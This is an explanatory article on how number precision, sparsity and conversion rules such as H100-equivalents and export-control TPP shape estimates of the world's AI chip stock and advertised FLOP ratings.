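# Number precision and FLOP counts in estimates of the world's AI chip stock

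## What is being counted and why precision matters

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built mainly for the matrix multiplications in AI models. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known families. Makers rate the chips in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), and the rating depends on precision, meaning how many bits store each number. The same chip does more operations per second when it uses fewer bits per number. A chip therefore has several correct ratings, and anyone adding up the world's chips has to choose which rating to use.

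Nvidia's Blackwell generation, announced in March 2024, shows how much a chip's rated speed depends on what is counted. One Blackwell product, the GB200, is a module with two GPUs. Its ratings work out to 5 petaFLOP/s (5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) per GPU with 16-bit numbers, 10 with 8-bit numbers and 20 with 4-bit numbers. All three figures assume sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips operations on zeros. Without it, they halve to 2.5, 5 and 10. Depending on the precision and whether sparsity is assumed, the total for a million of these GPUs can therefore be anywhere from 2.5 × 10²¹ to 2 × 10²² FLOP/s.

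Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's next-gen AI GPU is 4X faster than Hopper* (2024) explained that the new chip's headline figure at launch, 20 petaFLOP/s, was for 4-bit numbers, while the 4 petaFLOP/s quoted for Nvidia's previous flagship, the H100, was for 8-bit numbers. Comparing the two figures directly suggested a fivefold gain. With 8-bit numbers on both chips, the gain was 2.5 times, and a good part of that came from putting two pieces of silicon in one package.

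### Operations, chips and the stock

A FLOP is one addition or one multiplication. FLOP measures the amount of work and FLOP/s measures its speed, but chip makers often write both as "FLOPS" without saying which they mean.

Nearly all of the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication. The model's parameters are the numbers in large tables, and to process a token (a word or a piece of one), the chip multiplies a list of numbers by each table in turn. It computes each entry of the result by multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the products, so each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million parameters and requires 33.6 million FLOP per token.

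Running a finished model (inference) requires only this forward pass. Training also has to work out how to change each parameter. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes the three matrix multiplications that training requires in each layer: one for the forward pass, one to find how the error depends on the layer's inputs, and one to find how it depends on the parameters. Three multiplications at 2 FLOP each give the usual rule of thumb, 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this rule, counting only the parameters that are active for a given token. Its count leaves out the core of the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another and made up about 2% of the total in that model's pretraining.

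Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta previewed in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), has 288 billion active parameters, and the training data for the Llama 4 family came to more than 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth trained on 30 trillion of them, the rule gives about 6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion, or 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for its training.

The accelerator stock is the total of all AI chips that makers have delivered and that analysts assume are still in use. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps the main public estimate. According to its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. Those chips differ greatly in speed, so its *AI Chip Sales* database also counts them in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's 8-bit rating by the H100's. The total was more than 15 million H100-equivalents when *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data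 Explorer* presented the database.

A chip in that total may be training a model, answering users' questions or awaiting installation in a data centre. Even when everyone agrees on the precision, the stock's measured capacity depends on the intended job. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the stock's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit operations per second had grown 2.6 times.

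### How a floating-point number is stored

A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. One bit gives the sign. The exponent bits give a power of two, which sets how large or small a number the format can reach. The remaining bits form the mantissa, which supplies the digits after a leading 1 and so sets how close together neighbouring values lie. Darvish Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023), in *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*, a standard that the large chip makers share, give the value of a number with sign S, exponent field E and mantissa field M as:

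value = (−1)^S × 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M / 2^m)

Here m is the number of mantissa bits, and the bias is a fixed offset that lets the exponent field, which is never negative, also represent negative powers. When E is 0, the leading 1 is omitted and the power becomes 1 − bias, so the format can also represent zero and a few very small values. Each format's short name describes its layout. For example, E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, plus the sign.

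FP4 uses the E2M1 layout with an exponent bias of 1. An exponent field of 0 gives the values 0 and 0.5, a field of 1 gives 1 and 1.5, a field of 2 gives 2 and 3, and a field of 3 gives 4 and 6. The sign bit adds the negative of each nonzero value. Anything beyond 6 becomes 6 under the conversion rules in *Float stored in 4 bits*, part of the documentation for ONNX, a common file format for AI models.

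The table shows how 0.3 is stored in each number format that matters for AI chips. Each bit pattern gives the sign, then the exponent, then the mantissa.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Bits for 0.3 | Value stored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0 01111101 00110011001100110011010 | 0.30000001 | 0.000004% |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0 01101 0011001101 | 0.30004883 | 0.016% |
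| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0 01111101 0011010 | 0.30078125 | 0.26% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0 0101 010 | 0.3125 | 4.2% |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0 01101 01 | 0.3125 | 4.2% |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 00 1 | 0.5 | 67% |

In binary scientific notation, 0.3 is 1.2 × 2⁻². Every format in the table except FP4 can represent that exponent exactly, so the error comes from rounding the 0.2 to fit the mantissa. E4M3 has three mantissa bits, so it rounds 0.2 to the nearest eighth, which is 0.25. E5M2 has two and rounds to the nearest quarter, which is also 0.25. The two formats give different results for 0.28, which E4M3 stores as 0.28125 and E5M2 stores as 0.25. FP4 has no values between 0 and 0.5, so it rounds 0.3 to 0.5, which is slightly nearer.

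The two 16-bit formats divide their bits differently between range and precision. BF16 keeps all of FP32's exponent bits but only 7 of its 23 mantissa bits, so it covers the same range in steps about 65,000 times coarser. FP16's steps are eight times finer than BF16's, but its largest value is 65,504. FP8 also has two layouts, one with finer steps and one with a wider range. Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022) proposed both in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* because some networks need the finer layout for their parameters and the wider one for gradients, the values that determine how each parameter changes during training.

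The limited range of small formats causes practical problems. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats, records that when software converts 1,000 to E4M3, which is too small to hold it, one convention stores 448 and another stores "not a number". The standard allows both. The usual remedy is block scaling, in which a small group of numbers shares one scale factor and each number's few bits give its value relative to that scale. In the MXFP4 format of Darvish Rouhani and colleagues, 32 numbers share a power of two. With a suitable scale, FP4 stores 0.3 as 0.25, which cuts the error from 67% to 17%.

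### Rated speed and utilisation

The rated speed on a data sheet is a peak. It assumes that every arithmetic unit on the chip is busy in every cycle, and real training runs fall well short, because chips wait for data from memory and for results from one another. Utilisation measures the shortfall:

utilisation = model FLOP / (time × chips × rated speed)

Model FLOP means the operations that the model's own arithmetic requires, and leaves out any that the software repeats in order to save memory.

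Meta, for example, trained Behemoth in FP8 on 32,000 GPUs and reported 390 teraFLOP/s per GPU. At that rate, 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP take about 48 days without interruption. Meta did not name the chip in its announcement. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* lists the H100, without sparsity, at 990 teraFLOP/s for 16-bit operations and 1,980 for 8-bit. If Meta used H100s, the same run had a utilisation of 39% measured against the 16-bit rating and 20% measured against the 8-bit rating.

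Mixing the two ratings can produce large errors. An analyst who multiplies the 8-bit rating of 1,980 teraFLOP/s from a chip count by the 39% utilization from a paper that used the 16-bit rating will estimate that each chip delivers about 780 teraFLOP/s, twice what Meta got.

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is a training run's useful computation rate divided by the chip's rated peak, but papers differ in which rating they use, so their figures are easy to misread. The standard definition comes from Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM model. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) applies it to the H100 with the 16-bit rating, the only kind its code contains. Once developers began to train in FP8, they had to choose which precision's rating to divide by. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI computing systems, always uses the BF16 rating. *Evaluating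 MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) uses the rating for whichever precision the run used. Always dividing by the BF16 rating makes it easy to compare how much work two runs got out of the same chip. Matching the rating to the run's precision gives a better idea of how busy the arithmetic units were.

With 4-bit training the gap becomes very large. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) reports 86.3% utilisation for a run that did most of its matrix multiplications in FP4, but that figure is measured against the BF16 rating of 2,500 teraFLOP/s. Utilisation measured this way can exceed 100%, because the chips are faster in FP4 than in BF16. Nvidia lists FP4 as four times as fast as BF16 on the GB200 and six times as fast on its successor, the GB300. The run's utilisation would be about 22% against the GB200's FP4 rating, or 14% against the GB300's.

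Even the BF16 rating varies slightly between sources. To calculate utilization, the *Beam Model Technical Report* divides by 2,250 teraFLOP/s for its Blackwell GPUs, while Hu divides by 2,500. The report gives 21% utilization for steady running, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. These differences are small compared with a factor of two or four from precision.

### Two separate questions

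A chip count may overstate the computing power available for training in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some of the growth in the stock may only reflect a change in the unit of measurement, and developers may be unable to use the low-precision operations for training.

Estimates of computing capacity can mislead even when every chip's speed is quoted correctly. Suppose a company replaces each of its H100s with a B200, the ordinary server version of the Blackwell GPU. AnandTech lists the B200 at 2,250 teraFLOP/s for 16 bits, 4,500 for 8 bits and 9,000 for 4 bits. If the company used to quote 16-bit speed and now quotes 4-bit speed, its capacity seems to have grown from 990 to 9,000 teraFLOP/s per chip, or about nine times. The B200's higher speed at the same precision accounts for a factor of 2.3, and the change from 16 bits to 4 accounts for the remaining factor of four.

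Using one precision throughout removes the problem for these two chips, since the B200 is 2.3 times as fast as the H100 at both 16 and 8 bits. Epoch AI defends its unit by noting that speed usually rises in proportion as the number of bits falls, so in most cases the choice of format hardly affects the ratio between chips. This is right about ratios, but the argument is weaker for chips that break the pattern, such as the GB300 with its sixfold FP4 speed. It also doesn't prevent the error of converting the stock back into FLOP/s at 8 bits and comparing it with a forecast that assumed 16.

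Rounding does more damage in training than in inference, because training changes each parameter by tiny amounts, many thousands of times. In BF16 the next value above 0.30078 is 0.30273, so if a training step adds 0.0005 to 0.30078, the result rounds back to 0.30078. Developers avoid this with mixed-precision training, which uses a low-precision format for most matrix multiplications and a higher-precision one for sensitive steps. Nvidia's 4-bit recipe, for example, keeps the master copy of the parameters in FP32 and about 16% of the main layers in BF16. The 4-bit rating therefore applies to only part of the work, even in a run labelled "4-bit".

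It is uncertain how many developers train in FP8. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) found that BF16 was dominant in May 2025 and FP8 was only emerging, and projected that FP8 could become the standard by around 2028 if it followed the path of earlier formats. Four months later, Nvidia described FP8 training as "now widely adopted". Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying so because it uses FP8 ratings to sell its chips, but Epoch AI's figures probably do lag behind the leading companies. Epoch AI could identify the training format for only 272 of 837 models, many of the best-known recent models were missing, and early adopters of new formats tend to be near the frontier.

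Much less had been published about 4-bit training at that point. In September 2025, Nvidia reported training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, the longest documented 4-bit run at the time. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a seventieth of the estimate for Behemoth.

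## How fewer bits multiply a chip's advertised speed

Developers have documented few 4-bit training runs, but Nvidia prominently advertises the 4-bit speed of its newest GPUs. Most of the speed gain from using fewer bits comes from smaller multiplier circuits and having less data to move. Some of it, especially on the latest chips, comes from Nvidia's decisions about which formats to give chip area.

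### Why chips work faster on smaller numbers

A multiplier circuit does long multiplication in binary. It multiplies every digit of one mantissa by every digit of the other and adds the results, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. An FP32 mantissa has 24 digits, counting the leading 1, and needs 576 one-digit products. BF16 has 8 digits and needs 64, the more precise FP8 format has 4 and needs 16, and FP4 has 2 and needs 4.

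Halving the bits would allow about four times as many operations in the same area if a chip contained only multipliers. Chips usually gain only a factor of two because other parts, the biggest being the adder, shrink less. A matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products, and *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (Hayashi, Hoshino and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPUs keep the running total in FP32 even when the inputs are FP4. In a sum of 4,096 FP4 products, each product can be as large as 6 × 6 = 36, and the smallest above zero is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the total can reach 147,456 in steps of 0.25. Storing that exactly takes about 20 bits and a sign, so a multiplier for two-digit binary numbers feeds an adder about ten times as wide.

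Data movement gives the more regular factor of two, because the paths that feed the arithmetic units carry a fixed number of bytes per cycle, and each byte holds one 8-bit number or two 4-bit ones. A user's post on Nvidia's developer forum, *GB10 really does hit ~1 PFLOP NVFP4 (2:4 sparse)*, shows this on the GB10, a small desktop chip of the Blackwell generation. The chip reached about 256 teraFLOP/s when each 4-bit number was padded to fill a byte, and about 511 when two were packed into each byte. Data-centre chips behave similarly. Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler (2026), in *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need*, note that 4-bit numbers run at only the 8-bit rate on Blackwell unless the software uses the instruction for block-scaled formats.

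The same arithmetic applies to a chip's main memory. A GB300 can read 8 terabytes a second, which is 4 trillion 16-bit numbers, 8 trillion 8-bit numbers or 16 trillion 4-bit numbers. This matters because memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than computing speed, doubling about every 4 years compared with about every 2.3 years, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023).

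Block scaling slightly reduces the memory saved by using fewer bits. NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, gives every 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, so 16 numbers take up 72 bits, or 4.5 bits each. This is why Nvidia puts the memory saving at about 1.8 times relative to FP8 and 3.5 times relative to FP16, rather than 2 and 4 times.

The speedup also requires both inputs to a multiplication to use fewer bits. Many companies store a model's parameters in 4 bits but keep the activations (the intermediate values that the parameters multiply) in 16. This saves memory, but Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* explains that the arithmetic speeds up only if the activations are in 4 bits too.

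Some of a model's work isn't matrix multiplication. Attention includes a step called softmax, which requires the chip to compute many exponentials. According to Nvidia figures reprinted by the hardware news site Wccftech, an H100-generation GPU computes 4.5 trillion exponentials a second and the first Blackwell 5 trillion, an increase of 11%, while 8-bit matrix speed rose by a factor of 2.5. Hu (2026), in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4*, found that 4-bit units do not automatically make attention faster on Blackwell, because softmax and the waiting between steps take up most of the time once the matrix products are fast. Nvidia doubled the speed of computing exponentials on the GB300.

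### Rated speeds since 2020

The table gives Nvidia's ratings per GPU in teraFLOP/s, with sparse ratings in brackets. The numbers come from Nvidia's data sheets for the A100 and H100 and its specifications for the GB200, GB300 and Rubin. Where Nvidia rates a rack of 72 GPUs, the figure is the rack total divided by 72.

| GPU | FP32 | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 19.5 | 312 (624) | 624 (1,248), integers only | 1,248 (2,496), integers only |
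| H100 (2022) | 67 | 990 (1,979) | 1,979 (3,958) | none |
| GB200 (2024) | 80 | 2,500 (5,000) | 5,000 (10,000) | 10,000 (20,000) |
| GB300 (2025) | 83 | 2,500 (5,000) | 5,000 (10,000) | 15,000 (20,000) |
| Rubin (2026) | 130 | 4,000 (not listed) | 17,500 (not listed) | 35,000 (50,000) |

The largest jump in most rows is between FP32 and 16 bits, and bit width explains only part of it. The FP32 ratings are for the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units, while the other ratings are for Tensor Cores, circuits that only multiply small blocks of matrices. An H100 is 15 times as fast in 16-bit as in FP32. It reaches about half its 16-bit speed, or three of the four doublings, in TF32, a format that keeps FP32's range but has only 10 mantissa bits, so that Tensor Cores can handle FP32 data. In its 2023 data, Epoch AI found average gains over FP32 across chips of about 5 times for TF32, 8 for FP16,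 13 for 8-bit integers and 18 for 4-bit integers. It attributed the gains to smaller numbers, new matrix instructions and better handling of data on the chip.

A sparse rating on a data sheet is easy to mistake for a dense one. The H100 sheet prints only sparse ratings for its Tensor Cores, marked with a footnote, and the University of Tübingen, which runs a cluster of H100s, tells its users to halve them. The GB300 page prints both ratings for FP4 but only the sparse one for FP8 and 16-bit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* compares the B200's dense 8-bit rating, 4.5 petaFLOP/s, with the sparse rating of the B300 (the GPU in the GB300), 10 petaFLOP/s, which makes the newer chip seem more than twice as fast. The cloud company Verda calculates that, in dense terms, the GB300 is 11% faster than the B200 at both 8 and 16 bits.

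### Counting multiplications by zero

Nvidia introduced its form of sparsity, known as 2:4 structured sparsity, with the A100. It requires at least two of every four neighbouring numbers in one of the matrices to be zero. Suppose four parameters are 0.9, 0.1, −0.7 and 0.05. A developer replaces the two closest to zero with zeros, leaving 0.9, 0, −0.7 and 0. The chip stores only 0.9 and −0.7, along with their positions, first and third. It then picks out the first and third of the four inputs and does two multiplications, but the sparse rating counts four. Nvidia labelled these ratings "effective" when it introduced them.

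The circuits work as advertised. In the GB10 test, sparsity doubled the measured 4-bit speed from about 511 to between 1,014 and 1,022 teraFLOP/s. Finding matrices with zeros in the right places is harder. A company can remove half of a finished model's parameters, train it a little more to repair the damage, and then run it for users at the higher speed.

Sparsity is less suited to training from scratch. The parameters appear in only two of the three matrix multiplications that each layer needs in training. The forward pass can use the pattern directly. The multiplication that finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs uses the same table of parameters with its rows and columns swapped, so the zeros would have to follow the pattern down the columns as well as along the rows. The multiplication that finds how to change the parameters combines the layer's inputs with the errors, neither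 of which has zeros in the required pattern. Even if sparsity doubled the speed of the first two multiplications, the three would take 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2 units of time instead of 3, so training would be only 1.5 times as fast. The developer would also have to keep deciding which parameters to zero while all of them were still changing.

Large training runs therefore make little use of sparsity. Published utilisation figures for Blackwell runs use a peak of 2,250 or 2,500 teraFLOP/s, both dense ratings. In Nvidia's Rubin specifications, the ratings labelled "training" are dense and the one labelled "inference" is sparse. Anyone estimating training compute can ignore the sparse ratings in the bracketed column.

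### Where Blackwell's 20 petaFLOP/s came from

Blackwell's headline figure of 20 petaFLOP/s is about 20 times the H100's dense 16-bit rating of 0.99. Four factors make up the difference:

20 ≈ 0.99 × 4 (16 bits to 4) × 2 (sparsity) × 2 (two dies) × 1.26 (gain per die)

A die is a single piece of silicon. The H100 has one, and Blackwell has two in a package that software treats as one GPU. Only the last two factors, which multiply to about 2.5, make the chip faster at a job it could already do. Developers get the other eightfold gain only if they can move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers and also set half the entries in one matrix to zero.

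Nvidia's launch comparison showed a fivefold gain over the H100's sparse 8-bit rating. The move to 4 bits contributed a factor of 2, the extra die another factor of 2, and higher speed per die a factor of 1.25.

Even the factor of 1.25 comes largely from having more transistors. Wccftech's table lists 80 billion transistors for the H100 generation and 208 billion for Blackwell, or 104 billion per die. Each Blackwell die has 1.3 times as many transistors as an H100 and does about 1.26 times as many operations at the same precision. Blackwell is therefore no faster per transistor than the H100, which is perhaps unsurprising because both are made with versions of the same manufacturing process.

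### The thousandfold gain in eight years

In 2024 Nvidia also advertised a thousandfold increase in AI computing over eight years. Its chart went from 19 teraFLOP/s in FP16 for the Pascal generation in 2016 to 20,000 teraFLOP/s in FP4 for Blackwell, and the basis of the figures changed four times between the two.

| Generation | Speed in the chart (teraFLOP/s) | What the figure counts | Dense 16-bit speed |
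|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal (2016) | 19 | FP16 | 19 |
| Volta (2017) | 130 | FP16 on Tensor Cores | 125 |
| Ampere (2020) | 620 | 16-bit, sparse | 312 |
| Hopper (2022) | 4,000 | FP8, sparse | 990 |
| Blackwell (2024) | 20,000 | FP4, sparse | 2,500 |

With dense 16-bit numbers throughout, the gain is 132 times. That is still a very fast improvement, a doubling every 14 months or so, but it is an eighth of the advertised figure. Nor will it repeat easily, because much of it came from the introduction of Tensor Cores. Nvidia's comparison of the Volta and Ampere chips, which Wccftech reprints, lists Volta's 16-bit speed as 31.4 teraFLOP/s without Tensor Cores and 125 with them, so these account for a factor of four. The full breakdown is:

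1,050 ≈ 4 (fewer bits) × 2 (sparsity) × 4 (Tensor Cores) × 2 (two dies) × 16 (everything else)

"Everything else" covers smaller transistors, larger dies, higher power and better design. A sixteenfold gain in eight years is close to the older trend. Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.3 years for FP32 speed would give an elevenfold gain over the same period.

Nvidia had made a similar comparison in 2020, when it launched the A100 and listed a 20-fold speedup over Volta, from 15.7 teraFLOP/s in ordinary FP32 to 312 in sparse TF32. In ordinary FP32, the A100 was 1.25 times as fast as Volta.

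By 2026 the claim had grown to 40 million times more compute in ten years, Wccftech reported. Changes of precision can't explain much of that. Rubin's highest rating, 50,000 teraFLOP/s, is about 2,600 times Pascal's 19, so a factor of around 15,000 must come from something other than the speed of one chip. Nvidia most likely compared systems with very different numbers of chips.

### Clusters measured in zettaFLOP/s

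Announcements of large data centres multiply a chip's most favourable rating by the number of chips. In October 2025, Oracle (2025) announced Zettascale10, a design for clusters of up to 800,000 Nvidia GPUs with up to 16 zettaFLOP/s (16 × 10²¹ operations a second) of "peak performance", but did not state the precision. Dividing the total by the number of chips gives 20 petaFLOP/s each. TechRadar's *Oracle claims to have the largest AI supercomputer in the cloud* matched this figure to the GB300, and the table above lists it as that chip's sparse 4-bit rating.

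Nvidia is more open about a model site of its own, which has 40,000 Rubin GPUs and draws 100 megawatts. It lists that site's speed at each precision. Here are both clusters in zettaFLOP/s, with Oracle's restated from the GB300's ratings:

| Rating | Oracle, 800,000 GB300s | Nvidia, 40,000 Rubins |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, sparse | 16 | 2 |
| 4-bit, dense | 12 | 1.4 |
| 8-bit, dense | 4 | 0.7 |
| 16-bit, dense | 2 | 0.16 |

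Oracle's cluster offers a quarter of its advertised speed to a developer who trains in FP8 and an eighth to one who trains in BF16, before any losses in running it. These fractions would be the same if Oracle used the GB200, because the two chips differ only in dense 4-bit speed.

Someone could correctly describe either cluster in the table as having "2 zettaFLOP/s" by choosing a different precision for each, even though Oracle's has 20 times as many GPUs and is 12.5 times as fast at 16 bits. A total in zettaFLOP/s is therefore of little use without the chip count. With the chip count and the GPU model, a reader can work out every other rating.

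### Formats that Nvidia now favours

On the latest chips, dense speed no longer always doubles when the number of bits is halved. The GB300 raises dense 4-bit speed from its predecessor's 10 petaFLOP/s to 15, but its 8-bit and 16-bit floating-point speeds are unchanged. Its sparse 4-bit rating is still 20 petaFLOP/s, so the advertised peak is the same.

Nvidia made room for this partly by cutting circuits that serve other users. Hayashi and colleagues point out that it cut the GB300's units for FP64, the 64-bit format of scientific computing, by more than 90%. The chip's rated FP64 speed is about 1.4 teraFLOP/s, compared with 40 for the first Blackwell. Nvidia also cut 8-bit integer performance. Mazumder and colleagues give the B300 a rate of 167 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second, compared with 4,500 trillion for the B200. By that measure the B300 is slower than an A100 from 2020.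 An analyst who fills in an "8-bit" column therefore has to check whether the figure is for integers or floating-point numbers. This hardly mattered on the H100, where the two ratings were equal.

Rubin's dense ratings are 1.6 times the GB300's at 16 bits, 3.5 times at 8 bits and 2.3 times at 4 bits. Its 8-bit rating is 4.375 times its 16-bit rating. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (2026) gives this ratio as a reason to build new methods on FP8. A Rubin GPU is rated 4 times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits and almost 9 times as fast at 8 bits, so the number of H100s it counts as now depends on the precision chosen.

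The benefit of a new chip therefore depends much more than it used to on how a developer trains models. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a researcher's analysis of the specifications, guesses that a rack of Rubins will run most existing software 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a rack of GB300s. It compares this with Nvidia's claims for NVFP4 of 3.5 times for training and 5 times for inference. Dividing Rubin's 4-bit ratings of 35 and 50 petaFLOP/s by the first Blackwell's dense rating of 10 gives the same multiples. If that is how Nvidia got them, the fivefold figure compares a sparse rating with a dense one.

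Nvidia also projects that Rubin will need a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200 to train a large mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its parameters for each token) in a given time. Per GPU, Rubin's 16-bit rating is only 1.6 times the GB200's, while its 8-bit and 4-bit ratings are both 3.5 times as high. Nearly all of the projected saving is therefore plausible for low-precision training, but a developer who stays with BF16 would lose most of it.

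### Rebuilding precise numbers from 4-bit ones

Scientists who need FP64 have responded to the cuts by using the low-precision units instead. The method, called the Ozaki scheme after its inventor, works because a few small remainders can identify a large whole number. To multiply 8 by 11, for example, each number is first divided by 3, 5 and 7. The remainders are 2, 3 and 1 for 8, and 2, 1 and 4 for 11. Multiplying each pair and taking remainders again gives 1, 3 and 4. The only number below 105 with those remainders is 88, the correct product, and none of the multiplications used a number larger than 4.

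Mazumder and colleagues at ETH Zurich apply this to whole matrices. They scale the FP64 numbers into integers, take their remainders for many divisors, multiply the matrices of remainders on the 4-bit units and reconstruct the result. One FP64 matrix multiplication becomes 59 in FP4, but on a B300 the method still ran up to 83 times as fast as Nvidia's native FP64 routine.

That multiple reflects the B300's weak FP64 units as much as the speed of FP4. The method can also lose accuracy when one row contains both very large and very small numbers, because the scaling can cut digits off the small ones. According to GeekRadar's *How four-bit math beat native double precision by up to 83×* (2026), guaranteeing protection for numbers that differ by a factor of 65,536 takes 78 multiplications instead of 59.

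The same job takes 30 multiplications in FP8 and 59 in FP4. Dividing a GB200's dense ratings by these counts gives 5,000 / 30 = 167 teraFLOP/s of finished FP64 work through FP8 and 10,000 / 59 = 169 through FP4. The chip would get about the same amount done in either format, even though its FP4 rating is twice as high. FP4 does worse still as an exact substitute for 8-bit integer multiplication, since Hayashi and colleagues need nine FP4 multiplications for each one. How many operations in one format it takes to replace an operation in another depends on the job, and in AI training it depends on how much rounding the model can tolerate.

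Nvidia (2026) ships a version of the scheme that uses 8-bit integers, and reports speedups over native FP64 of 3.9 times on the GB200 and 5.5 times on Rubin. But for the long, thin matrices in one fluid-dynamics-style calculation, *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) found that preparing the numbers added so much overhead that emulation could not compete with the GB200's native units. Nvidia's specifications for Rubin include emulated speeds of 400 teraFLOP/s for FP32 matrix multiplication, compared with a native rating of 130, and about 200 for FP64, compared with a native 33. Even an "FP32" rating can thus describe work that the chip does in another format.

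## How chips are converted into H100-equivalents

The H100 became the unit for counting AI chips because it was the most widely used chip in 2023 and 2024. Since an H100-equivalent (H100e) is the ratio of a chip's rating to the H100's, the effect of precision mostly cancels out, as long as both ratings are dense and use the same number of bits. How fully it cancels depends on the chip and the conversion rule.

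### Three conversion rules

Analysts use three rules:

16-bit rule: H100e = dense 16-bit speed / 990 teraFLOP/s

8-bit rule: H100e = dense 8-bit speed / 1,979 teraFLOP/s

TPP rule: H100e = total processing performance / 15,800

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's rated speed in teraFLOP/s at a given precision, multiplied by that precision in bits. The H100's TPP is about 15,800 at either 16-bit precision (990 × 16) or 8-bit precision (1,979 × 8).

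The rules give the same result for Nvidia's A100. It has a 16-bit speed of 312 teraFLOP/s, an 8-bit speed of 624 teraFLOP/s and a TPP of 4,992. Dividing each by the H100's corresponding figure gives 0.32, so a million A100s count as about 320,000 H100e.

Epoch AI used the 16-bit rule in its 2024 estimate of how many chips the largest technology companies owned. The choice hardly affected its figures for Nvidia chips, because Epoch divided Nvidia's revenue by typical prices and, for simplicity, treated every chip sold from 2023 onwards as an H100. It made more difference for Google, whose chips Epoch estimated partly from their power consumption. That method gave about 650,000 H100e if the whole fleet was as efficient as Google's TPU v4. The TPU v4 is no faster at 8 bits than at 16, so the 8-bit rule would have given only about half as many.

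Epoch AI now uses the 8-bit rule in its database of chip sales and in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains its estimates of how much computing power each leading AI company uses. Because some chips have no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI takes each chip's highest rating at "8-bit (or greater)" precision, which for those chips is usually the 16-bit rating. It still divides by the H100's 8-bit speed. A chip that matched the H100 at 16 bits but had no 8-bit mode would therefore count as half an H100. That is fair for 8-bit work, since the chip would have to do it at its 16-bit speed.

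The newsletter ChinaTalk used Epoch's rule to count the chips available to Chinese companies. Its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100e, including chips that those companies rent abroad.

Total processing performance (TPP) is a measure from US export controls. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, uses it to compare chips whose sale to China is debated, and the AI 2027 scenario used it to count the world's chips.

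### How the export rules define TPP

The US Commerce Department's export-control agency set out the definition in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do per second, in trillions. Data sheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the rated speed. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip multiplies 4-bit parameters by 16-bit activations, the bit length is 16. The precision of the running total makes no difference. The calculation uses only dense speeds.

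Multiplying by the bit length lets regulators use the same limits for every format. The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, 600 trillion at 8 bits, or 1,200 trillion at 4 bits. The A100 is just above it at 4,992. Lower thresholds of 2,400 and 1,600 apply to chips that also have a high TPP per square millimetre of silicon. Nvidia designed the H20, a cut-down relative of the H100 with a TPP of 2,368, for sale in China under these rules.

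At 15,800, the H100 is at 3.3 times the main export threshold of 4,800 and 9.9 times the threshold of 1,600. The Institute for Progress writes that the H100 and its successor the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed, exceed the export thresholds "by almost 10x", which is right only for the threshold of 1,600.

Many chips can work at several precisions, and the Bureau of Industry and Security requires exporters to use whichever gives the highest TPP. For the A100 this makes no difference:

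312 × 16 = 624 × 8 = 1,248 × 4 = 4,992

For the GB300, the later Blackwell chip with extra 4-bit speed, it does:

2,500 × 16 = 5,000 × 8 = 40,000, but 15,000 × 4 = 60,000

The definition has no minimum precision, so FP4 counts and the chip's total processing performance is 60,000. That makes it equivalent to 3.8 H100s. The figure would be 2.5 without FP4.

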